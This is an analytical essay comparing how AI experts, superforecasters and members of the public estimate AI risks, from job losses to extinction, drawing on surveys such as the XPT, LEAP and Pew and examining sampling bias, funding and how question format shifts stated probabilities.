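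Very small probabilities are hard to state as well as to test. Members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when XPT researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee, commenting on the tournament's announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the team had not tested this. Until somebody does, the difference between 0.1 percent and 1 percent in an expert survey deserves little weight.

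Forecasts of smaller harms are more promising because people can check them within a few years. The median LEAP expert expected reported cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. A good record on such questions would show that experts can predict at least some of AI's damage. It would be weak evidence about their extinction forecasts, but more relevant than a good record of forecasting AI's results on mathematics tests.

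### Who becomes an expert, and who pays

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates in their survey. They invited some participants and let others nominate themselves, and participants rated only the risks in their own specialities, which they may have considered especially serious. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, no more than 27 percent picked any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth for severity. A survey of specialists can therefore produce high estimates for many risks without general agreement about which matter most.

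The XPT had a similar problem. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meeting of the Effective Altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually committed to the subject. The selection was deliberate in the 2023 debates, where the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the Effective Altruism community referred people to the concerned group.

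The 2023 survey of researchers did much more to avoid this. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading venues. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not its risks, and the organisers paid people to take part. Fifteen percent responded. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate probably reduced the overall estimate slightly.

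However, no sampling method can remove the effect of people choosing their field partly because of their views on AI risk. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity may decide not to build it, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to join a safety institute. AI researchers as a group may therefore be somewhat too relaxed, and risk specialists somewhat too worried. This could explain part of the difference between the 2023 survey and the Delphi study, but their questions were too different to tell how much.

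Employers may also influence what experts believe. In a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, industry toxicologists saw lower risks from chemicals than university toxicologists did, though people who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to work for chemical companies. Either way, a panel made up mostly of industry scientists would have given a different "expert view" from a panel of professors.

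There is less evidence of such a pattern in AI. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Fewer than twenty respondents came from industry, so the small difference between industry staff and academics could be chance. In the 2023 survey, the median answers from industry and university researchers were both at least 5 percent. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but they asked about AI's progress and adoption, where employers have less interest in a reassuring answer.

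It is also harder to tell which way incentives might bias experts in AI than in the chemical industry. A chemical company benefits if people think its products are harmless. An AI company wants customers to feel safe, but it also wants investors to believe that its systems are extraordinarily powerful, and warning about their dangers can help with that. Safety organisations would find it harder to raise money if the danger turned out to be small. These incentives don't show that anyone is insincere, but they make an expert's job a poor guide to the direction of any bias, except perhaps among people whose work depends on the risk being large.

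Funding is another possible source of bias in the surveys. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the analysis. Field received support from the Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. Open Philanthropy, which also pays for work to reduce AI risk, funded the 2023 debates and helped to fund LEAP. AI Impacts argues that it had little financial reason to distort its results, because money for such surveys was easy to find and much of it was spent on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

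There is no sign that a funder changed any of these results, and the debates that Open Philanthropy paid for produced the lowest of these estimates for 2100. The overlap between the projects is a bigger concern. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, the debates and LEAP, often with the same researchers and similar questions, and many of the worried experts in the XPT and the debates came from the Effective Altruism movement. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

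## Do experts and the public rate the same AI risks differently?

Polls of the public and surveys of experts usually contain different questions, so comparing their results reveals little about whether the two groups disagree. In four recent studies, both groups answered the same questions, and the experts were more positive about AI than the public in all four. Where a study covered many possible effects of AI, the two groups ranked those effects in a similar order. They differ more in how good or bad they expect AI to be overall than in which effects they consider worst.

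The largest comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. It counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had been an author or presenter at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

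### A large gap in level, a small one in order

The experts and the public differed greatly on general questions about AI. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of adults. Fifteen percent of the experts expected a negative effect, compared with 35 percent of adults. Fifty-one percent of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

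Experts and the public can give very different answers without disagreeing about AI. Seventy-six percent of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, while 24 percent of the public thought so and 43 percent expected harm. People who build or study AI will probably gain more from it than most other workers, so both groups could be right about themselves.

McClain and colleagues also asked about AI's effect on ten areas of American life over the same 20 years. The results are below, in percent. The rest of the respondents expected an equal mix of good and bad or were unsure. Some figures are sums of rounded percentages and may be off by a point.

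| Area | Experts: positive | Public: positive | Experts: negative | Public: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 4 | 19 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 9 | 36 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 9 | 31 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 | 39 |
| The environment | 36 | 20 | 38 | 25 |
| Criminal justice | 32 | 18 | 31 | 32 |
| Personal relationships | 21 | 8 | 43 | 47 |
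| The news people get | 18 | 10 | 56 | 51 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 61 | 50 |

A larger share of experts than of the public was positive about AI in every area, but the areas fall in nearly the same order for both groups. Both were most hopeful about medical care and least hopeful about relationships, news and elections. The rank correlation between the two sets of positive answers is about 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

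Experts were also more likely than the public to expect harm to elections and the environment, partly because more of them had an opinion. Thirty percent of adults were unsure how AI would affect the environment, compared with 5 percent of experts. Counting only the positive answers therefore makes the public look more pessimistic than it is, because many people who didn't expect a benefit didn't expect harm either.

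The gap between experts and the public in the survey depended heavily on the specific worry. Seventy percent of experts and 66 percent of adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. Adults worried somewhat more than experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data. They worried much more about AI weakening the connection between people (57 percent, compared with 37 percent of experts) and about job loss (56 percent, compared with 25 percent). These two worries account for about two-thirds of the total difference across the seven in the survey.

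### Jobs in general and jobs in particular

The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses in general, but the two groups were equally likely, on average, to expect losses in particular occupations. Sixty-four percent of adults and 39 percent of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years. When McClain and colleagues asked about ten occupations, an average of 45 percent of each group expected losses.

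Seventy-three percent of both experts and adults expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60 percent of both groups expected fewer for journalists. A larger share of adults than experts expected losses among teachers, musicians and doctors. Experts were more pessimistic about lawyers and truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of adults.

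The experts may have thought that new kinds of work would replace the jobs lost in these occupations, since 19 percent of them expected AI to increase the total number of jobs, compared with only 5 percent of adults. The ten occupations also leave out most of the workforce. People may also answer a question about jobs in general based on their overall feeling about AI, but think about the actual work when asked about cashiers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that answers to the general question don't reliably indicate whether the public overestimates the threat to a particular kind of work.

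### Seventy-one scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about risk directly and covered many more possibilities in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from promoting innovation to destroying humanity. They recruited 1,100 people in Germany through a survey company and 119 academics from their own networks and from AI conferences and publications. The academics needed at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field.

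Each participant saw 15 of the statements, chosen at random, and rated how likely each one was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted the six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points. The averages across all the scenarios were as follows.

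| Rating | Experts | Public | Experts minus public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | 20.5 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | 15.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the largest is only about half a step on the scale. Even the experts' average rating for overall value was slightly below zero, though that difference from zero could be chance. The averages mean little because they depend on which scenarios the researchers included. Both groups would have given more positive ratings to a list with more medical uses and fewer rogue machines.

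The two groups again agreed much more about the order of the scenarios. Across all 71, their average ratings correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value. Brauner and colleagues do not report a correlation for risk, but their published averages give one of about 0.80. The true agreement is probably a little higher, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario and chance errors in small samples weaken correlations.

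Experts' averages were more spread out than the public's. Brauner and colleagues take this as a sign of more nuanced judgment, which may be right, but sample size and careless answers could also explain it. Averages from 25 experts vary more by chance than averages from the 230 or so members of the public who rated each scenario. The public also answered quickly, finishing 75 ratings and several other questionnaires in a median of 9.8 minutes, and careless answers tend to pull averages towards the middle.

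The ratings clearly aren't literal measures of harm, since both groups rated criminal misuse of AI as worse than AI destroying humanity (−66 versus −43 for the public, −92 versus −81 for experts). Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that brief scenarios like these capture quick emotional reactions better than careful thought.

### Which scenarios divide the groups

Some of the scenarios on which the groups differed, and one on which they mostly agreed, are below, with ratings rounded to whole numbers.

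| What AI does within ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| Escapes human control | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| Drives cars by itself | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| Creates many jobs | 16 | −31 | −21 | 29 |
| Favours certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
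| Writes news by itself | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
| Supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |

The public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI, while the experts thought it unlikely. Both groups expected self-driving cars to arrive, but only the public considered them risky. Better forecasts of what AI will be able to do would not narrow disagreements like the one over self-driving cars, because the two groups already agree about that.

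The experts rated the risk higher than the public did in 17 of the 71 scenarios. Many of these 17 involve surveillance, biased treatment, control over information or deliberate misuse. Few experts rated each scenario, so their average could easily be off by 25 points in either direction, and most of these differences, taken individually, could be due to chance. But the differences are consistent with McClain and colleagues' much larger survey, in which experts worried as much as the public about bias and inaccurate information.

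The public rated almost every scenario as risky, even AI creating many jobs, increasing many people's wealth and helping people have better relationships, all of which the experts considered safe. The public put only 3 scenarios on the safe side of the scale, while the experts put 18 there. AI creating more jobs poses no obvious personal danger to participants, so some of these ratings probably express a general unease about AI, as the affect heuristic would predict.

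Experts also linked risk and benefit less closely than the public did. Members of the public who gave AI higher average risk ratings tended to give it lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was −0.30. An expert who worried about AI was therefore less likely than a worried member of the public to also see little benefit in it.

When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, experts and the public both saw riskier uses of AI as less useful, and to much the same degree. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.53 for experts and −0.52 for the public. The groups might differ when people are compared simply because the general population includes many who dislike AI altogether, and few of them become AI researchers.

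### More benefit or less risk?

Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each person's ratings of risk and benefit contributed to their overall opinion of AI. For the public, the result was

value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

with ratings written as fractions, so that 34.7 becomes 0.347. The equation makes it possible to ask what the public would think of AI if it saw the same risks and benefits as the experts. Brauner and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is only an illustration based on their averages. With the public's own ratings, the equation gives

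−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.347 + 0.703 × (−0.052) = −0.198

which is almost exactly the value the public reported. With the experts' ratings of risk and benefit in their place, it gives

−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.193 + 0.703 × 0.153 = 0.002

The public's opinion of AI would therefore rise by 0.200, from clearly negative to neutral. The higher benefit rating contributes 0.144 of that change, or 72 percent, and the lower risk rating contributes 0.056. With the weights from the experts' equation, the share from benefit is 81 percent. By this calculation, the public likes AI less than experts do mainly because it sees less benefit, and to a lesser extent because it sees more risk.

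The same arithmetic casts some doubt on a conclusion that Brauner and colleagues emphasise, that experts give risk less weight than the public does. The experts' weight for risk is smaller, at −0.195. But their equation also has a lower intercept (−0.101), and for the public's ratings the two differences cancel out, so both equations give a value of −0.20. The groups reached different overall opinions because they saw different risks and benefits, and the difference in weights mattered little.

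There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 72 percent. Regression shows which ratings go together, not whether one causes another. If a single feeling about AI produces both the risk rating and the benefit rating, dividing the gap between them has little meaning. The questions about benefit and value were also very similar, and the public's answers to them correlated at 0.87, so benefit was bound to look important. The risk question was about danger to the participant personally, while the benefit and value questions were not limited in that way. The researchers also asked about risk to society but left it out because the answers were so close to those about personal risk.

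The American survey offers some independent support. McClain and colleagues asked experts and the public how likely AI was to make people more productive and how likely it was to cause major harm to humans. Seventy-four percent of experts and 17 percent of adults considered the productivity gain extremely or very likely, a gap of 57 points. The figures for major harm were 20 and 35 percent, a gap of 15 points, though "major harm" is much vaguer than the catastrophes in surveys of probability. Experience may explain part of the disagreement about benefits. Among people who had used chatbots, 61 percent of experts and 33 percent of other adults had found them extremely or very helpful.

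### Expecting less from AI

The public is more negative about AI than experts are, but this does not seem to be because people expect AI to become extremely powerful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of spring 2026, experts rated AI's importance by 2040 at 8.06 on average, on a scale where electricity is an 8. Members of the public averaged 7.25 and had hardly changed their view since 2025. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would handle software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median member of the public expected this by 2037.

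The experts expected AI to have larger and more positive effects than the public did. Of LEAP's experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of its public panel. Seventy-three percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49 percent of the public. But about two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

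The public seems to expect AI to be less useful but more independent than experts do. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of adults but only a quarter of experts considered it extremely or very likely that AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years. Germans were also more inclined than the experts to believe that AI would escape human control.

Experts' forecasts may also partly reflect their hopes. In the German study, experts who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to view them more favourably, with a correlation of 0.39. There was no significant relationship among the public. Knowledge could explain the experts' pattern, if those who know most about AI's progress also know most about its uses. Optimism could also explain it, if people who like a technology tend to believe it will succeed.

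### Agreement about restraint

Experts and the public are closest on whether AI needs more control, even though experts are more excited about AI. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of adults and 56 percent of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Fifty-five percent of adults and 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly or in the government to regulate it effectively.

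Experts and the public may disagree about how strict AI rules should be even when equal percentages of each say that the government won't go far enough. A person who wants a few safety tests and a person who wants a ban could both give that answer.

In a 2025 survey, members of the public were more likely than AI practitioners to oppose letting companies train AI on publicly available material, such as videos and social media posts, without explicit consent. The survey, reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), covered 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, meaning people who research or develop AI in universities or companies. Ninety percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners said companies should not be able to do this, while 4 percent of the public and 31 percent of practitioners said they should. Most practitioners therefore supported a restriction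 that would make their own work slower and more expensive.

### How the choice of people changes the gap

Like the other studies, Loakman and Lin found that practitioners viewed AI more favourably than the public did, but their respondents were far more negative overall. Eighty-three percent of the public and 46 percent of practitioners surveyed thought AI was currently having a negative effect on society. A randomly chosen practitioner would have given a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Both groups named similar areas in which AI does most harm, with the reliability of information first.

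Three of the studies asked about AI's long-term effect in similar terms. The percentages who expected it to be positive are below.

| Study | Period and place | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 20 years, United States | 56 | 17 | 39 |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | About 10 years, society in general | 33 | 10 | 23 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 20 years, United States | 57.5 | 42 | 15.5 |

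The gap is more than twice as large in the first study as in the last, mostly because the studies sampled the public differently. Public opinion had not become much more favorable in the meantime, since only 16 percent of adults in Pew's February 2026 survey expected a positive effect. LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and weighting them by age or education would not make them typical in other ways. Different answer options may also have contributed.

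The choice of experts matters just as much. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 51 percent of practitioners expected AI's long-term effect to be negative, compared with 15 percent of experts in McClain and colleagues' American survey. This gap was wider than the one between experts and adults on the same question within the American survey. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange website. Most of their respondents were European, and 30 percent of their "public" worked in technology. They criticise the American survey for using a standing panel, but Pew recruits that panel at random, while anyone could answer Loakman and Lin's survey through a link on Reddit.

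Small or unusual samples can reverse a result. The German public rated AI as more likely to become conscious within ten years than experts did (−11 versus −52). When Loakman and Lin asked whether AI can think and be conscious, practitioners were more open to this than the public, though most people in both groups rejected it. The two surveys asked different questions, but people who answer surveys about AI on Reddit may also have unusually firm opinions about it.

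Even the best expert sample has problems. Only 12 percent of the specialists McClain and colleagues identified completed the survey. Of those who did, 40 percent were students and 74 percent were men. No official count of AI experts exists, so the researchers could not weight the answers to correct for this. In the German study, fewer than half of the 119 academics described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Of the academics, 78 percent were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample.

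These differences fit Rowe and Wright's objection to earlier research, that experts and laypeople differ in much besides expertise. In the American survey, though, sex and age explain little of the gap. Among men, 63 percent of experts and 22 percent of other adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The figures were 36 and 12 percent among women, and 57 and 21 percent among people under 30. In each group, experts were roughly three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect.

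## Does the public think an AI catastrophe more likely than experts do?

The public is more negative about AI than experts are, but in the most recent comparison it thought a moderate-sized AI disaster less likely than experts did. Surveys conflict on which group thinks human extinction from AI more likely, and the form of the question can change people's answers far more than expertise does.

### A disaster that kills fifty people

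The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median member of the public gave a 35 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Superforecasters also thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Their two answers together imply a 35 percent chance by 2035, the same chance the public gave for 2050.

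The threshold is low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be either an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. Members of the public may have given a lower number because they imagined something more exotic, such as a machine uprising, when they read "AI-driven event".

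LEAP's public panel is unusually diligent. Murphy and colleagues built it mainly from people who had worked on the Institute's earlier projects, which lasted several weeks. The Institute had found them through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays research participants. The team invited about 2,600 of them, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high school education because too few from these groups had joined. It weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. In the first three surveys, participants spent a median of 29 minutes on five or six questions, while Pew aims for 10 to 15 minutes for a whole survey.

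Less careful people might have answered differently. Murphy and colleagues checked for this in the early surveys by comparing panel members who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison did not cover the question about a deadly event, which came later, because the early surveys were about progress and adoption.

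The public may consider a disaster less likely because it expects AI to progress more slowly. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 and the public expected 50 percent. But superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts and still gave the highest probability of a disaster, so expectations about progress cannot fully explain the difference.

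### The same question about extinction

The 2026 survey also covered the likelihood that more than a tenth of humanity would die, but the Institute's summary omits the public's median. The closest substitute is a survey of 912 college graduates that the Institute ran alongside the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about AI. The graduates' answers fell between those of the specialists and the superforecasters. The medians from both projects are below, in percent.

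| Event | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP) | 35 | 62 | 70 |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 (XPT) | 2 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 (XPT) | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The superforecasters gave the highest probability of the smaller disaster and by far the lowest probability of extinction. These two estimates came from different superforecasters in different years, but they are consistent, because a forecaster can be confident that a powerful new technology will at some point kill fifty people and equally confident that it won't kill everybody.

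The relative gap between experts and superforecasters also grew with the severity of the event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the XPT gave a 20 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' 9 percent. For extinction, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters'. A comparison between experts and the public could easily depend on the severity of the disaster in the same way.

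### Voters who gave higher numbers

In an earlier study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) found that the public thought AI disasters more likely than experts did. They surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts in October 2023. The experts had written papers for one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years. Both groups considered 18 harms that advanced AI might cause in "the next decade or two", from weaker privacy and job losses to terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilisation and extinction. They gave each harm a probability from 0 to 100 percent and rated its impact on society from negligible to catastrophic.

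Voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than experts did, by 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact. If these figures are on the log-odds scale, which is standard for the type of regression the researchers describe, the differences are fairly modest. Voters would give about 25 percent to a harm that experts considered 20 percent likely, and would rate its impact at about 66 out of 100 if experts rated it 50. The two groups differed more over the likelihood of existential risks, such as extinction. Voters would give 18 percent or more to a risk that experts considered 10 percent likely.

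The two groups still ranked the harms similarly. Both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Voters were especially concerned about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. They also tended to link dangers that experts treated as more separate, so voters who thought misuse likely often expected geopolitical trouble too.

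Neither sample was ideal. The researchers emailed about 8,000 experts, and only 1.5 percent agreed to take part. The email's subject line mentioned "Societal-Scale AI Risks", which may have attracted experts with strong opinions, while voters saw an advertisement for a survey about "societal issues". After weighting to match the electorate, the voter sample was about as informative as a random sample of 140 people.

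Participants also spent little time on each question. The median voter finished in 10.3 minutes, an average of at most about 16 seconds for each of the 38 main questions. Most of the questions included an example of what might go wrong. The example for the collapse of civilisation was AI taking over food production and people then losing control of it, causing mass famine. Such examples can make an outcome seem more likely, but they would have to influence voters more than experts to explain the difference between the groups.

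The impact ratings are also hard to take literally. The researchers asked how much impact human extinction would have on society, and surely the only sensible answer is the maximum. Yet people's ratings of extinction varied, and they correlated strongly with their ratings of an AI takeover of government, at 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters. Some people in both groups may have left the slider near zero because they thought extinction was impossible, or may have used it to express a general feeling about AI. Either would make it harder to separate likelihood from severity, which the survey was designed to do.

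Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not claim to know which group is right. They suggest that experts may be complacent, since some work on the technology that causes the risks, or that voters may be too easily frightened by emotive subjects such as terrorism. The German study by Brauner and colleagues also found the public less inclined than experts to dismiss the idea that AI might destroy humanity.

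### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

People's stated probabilities of extinction may not be stable enough for these comparisons. After the graduates in the XPT's public survey gave percentages, the researchers showed them the odds of various other events and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

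The median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths, which would justify enormous spending on prevention, and about 270, which would justify very little. By comparison, the AI experts' estimate of extinction was only about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

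Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discussed the survey in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thinks people who choose a low probability often can't tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000, because almost nothing they deal with in an ordinary day is that rare, though examples give them a sense of scale.

But the examples can also act as an anchor, meaning that people start from a listed number and don't move far enough from it. When the researchers repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been badly calibrated, as Karger says, or they may have meant that the risk was as low as the list allowed. In the second case, both the 2 percent and the 1 in 30 million mean little more than "very unlikely".

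The format may matter too. A commenter on the Institute's announcement of the results noted that a 0.1 percent chance of extinction sounds low while one in a thousand sounds high, although they are equal. People usually see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and long odds in lotteries. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Asking people a second time may also have suggested that their first answer was wrong.

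To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples, researchers could show some people the same examples as percentages and ask others a "1 in X" question with only common events as examples. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed almost the same experiment.

Reference points can make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure was about 1 in 50,000. But this was a single guess, and Karger doesn't yet know whether such examples help on average. Researchers can also check estimates of sting deaths against records, but they have no such records for human extinction.

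### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

Many people answer "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. Psychologists call the surplus of these answers the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2023) presented probabilities to 1,202 people in words, in numbers or in both, and found that the blip was smaller when people saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw only words. Clearer wording may therefore help, but it doesn't solve the problem of people having to answer when they have no opinion.

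A few answers like this can make one group look much more worried than another. Suppose everyone who has an opinion about extinction puts the chance at 1 percent. If 20 in every 100 members of the public have no idea and answer 50, the public's average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 percent

If only 5 in every 100 experts have no idea, the experts' average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 percent

The public now seems three times as pessimistic as experts, although among people who have an opinion, the median is 1 percent in both groups. The surveys may conflict partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated averages, while the figures from LEAP and the XPT are medians. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check how many voters chose exactly 50.

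Similarly, the median answer from the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk was 50 percent, the midpoint of a 40 to 60 percent range that someone with no idea would probably choose. Many in the audience gave higher figures, so uncertainty cannot fully explain the result.

Rounding distorts answers at the low end of the scale. The slider in the voter survey moved in steps of 1 percentage point, so a person who thought the chance of extinction was 1 in 10,000 had to choose between zero and a number a hundred times too high. The slider also started at zero, which would have pulled careless answers down, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

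The probability a person gives can also differ greatly from what they seem to mean by it. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then suggested a chance of about 15 percent. That is extremely pessimistic by the standards of the surveys above, and five times the median for the AI experts in the XPT.

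### Are experts any better at this?

Nobody had asked AI experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" question when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. Both groups could be expected to do better than the public, because superforecasters have practised with small probabilities and many of the experts had thought about extinction for years. But the format changed the public's answers so much that even a small fraction of that effect would matter. If it lowered the AI experts' estimate by a factor of only 100, the estimate would fall from 3 percent to 0.03 percent, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate.

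Experts may rely on round numbers and other people's estimates. Different versions of the extinction question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers produced medians of 5, 5 and 10 percent. The XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The list may have influenced people who had no firm opinion, but it can't have determined the answers, since the superforecasters saw it too and ended up at 0.38 percent.

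Participants in the XPT who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this is because some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient. That seems plausible, but a difference in how people use numbers would produce the same pattern. If one expert writes "1 percent" for anything improbable and another writes "0.01 percent", the first will seem more worried about every danger on the list.

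The Institute has begun testing different formats on questions with known answers, such as how often people die from lightning or falling refrigerators. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. If those results hold up, researchers could use the best format to ask experts and the public about AI. They would still have to assume that a method that works for lightning also works for events that have never happened. Karger suggests moving toward such events in stages, for example by asking about deaths from lightning in fifty years' time, for which the present rate is only a rough guide.

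### More alarm at a lower probability

If LEAP's figures are right, the public is more worried about AI than experts are, even though it thinks a deadly AI event is less likely. Both can be true because a person's alarm also depends on how bad the event would be, whether they agreed to the risk, what they expect to gain from AI and whether they trust the people in charge.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a person wants AI companies to slow down if

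p × s > b

where p is the probability of a disaster, s is how bad the person thinks it would be, and b is the benefit they would lose if development slowed. An expert might have p = 0.62, s = 10 and b = 8. The expected harm is then 6.2, which is less than the benefit, so the expert would rather continue. A member of the public might have p = 0.35, s = 20 and b = 3. The expected harm is 7, more than twice the benefit, so this person wants to slow down even though they think a disaster only about half as likely. The two probabilities come from LEAP, but the other numbers are invented.

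Some evidence suggests that the groups differ on s and b. In the voter survey, the difference between voters and experts was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. On benefits, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people a year by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but fewer. Someone who expects less from rapid progress gives up less by slowing it down, so even a fairly small risk may not seem worth taking.

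A lack of consent could raise s, because the same number of deaths may seem worse when the victims had no choice, as Starr's work on voluntary risks suggested. Most people have had no say in how companies develop AI, even if they choose to use a chatbot. Distrust is harder to fit into the model. Someone who distrusts AI companies may expect more accidents, which raises p, or may simply resent having those companies decide what risks everyone else should bear. A survey that asks only for a probability won't measure that resentment.

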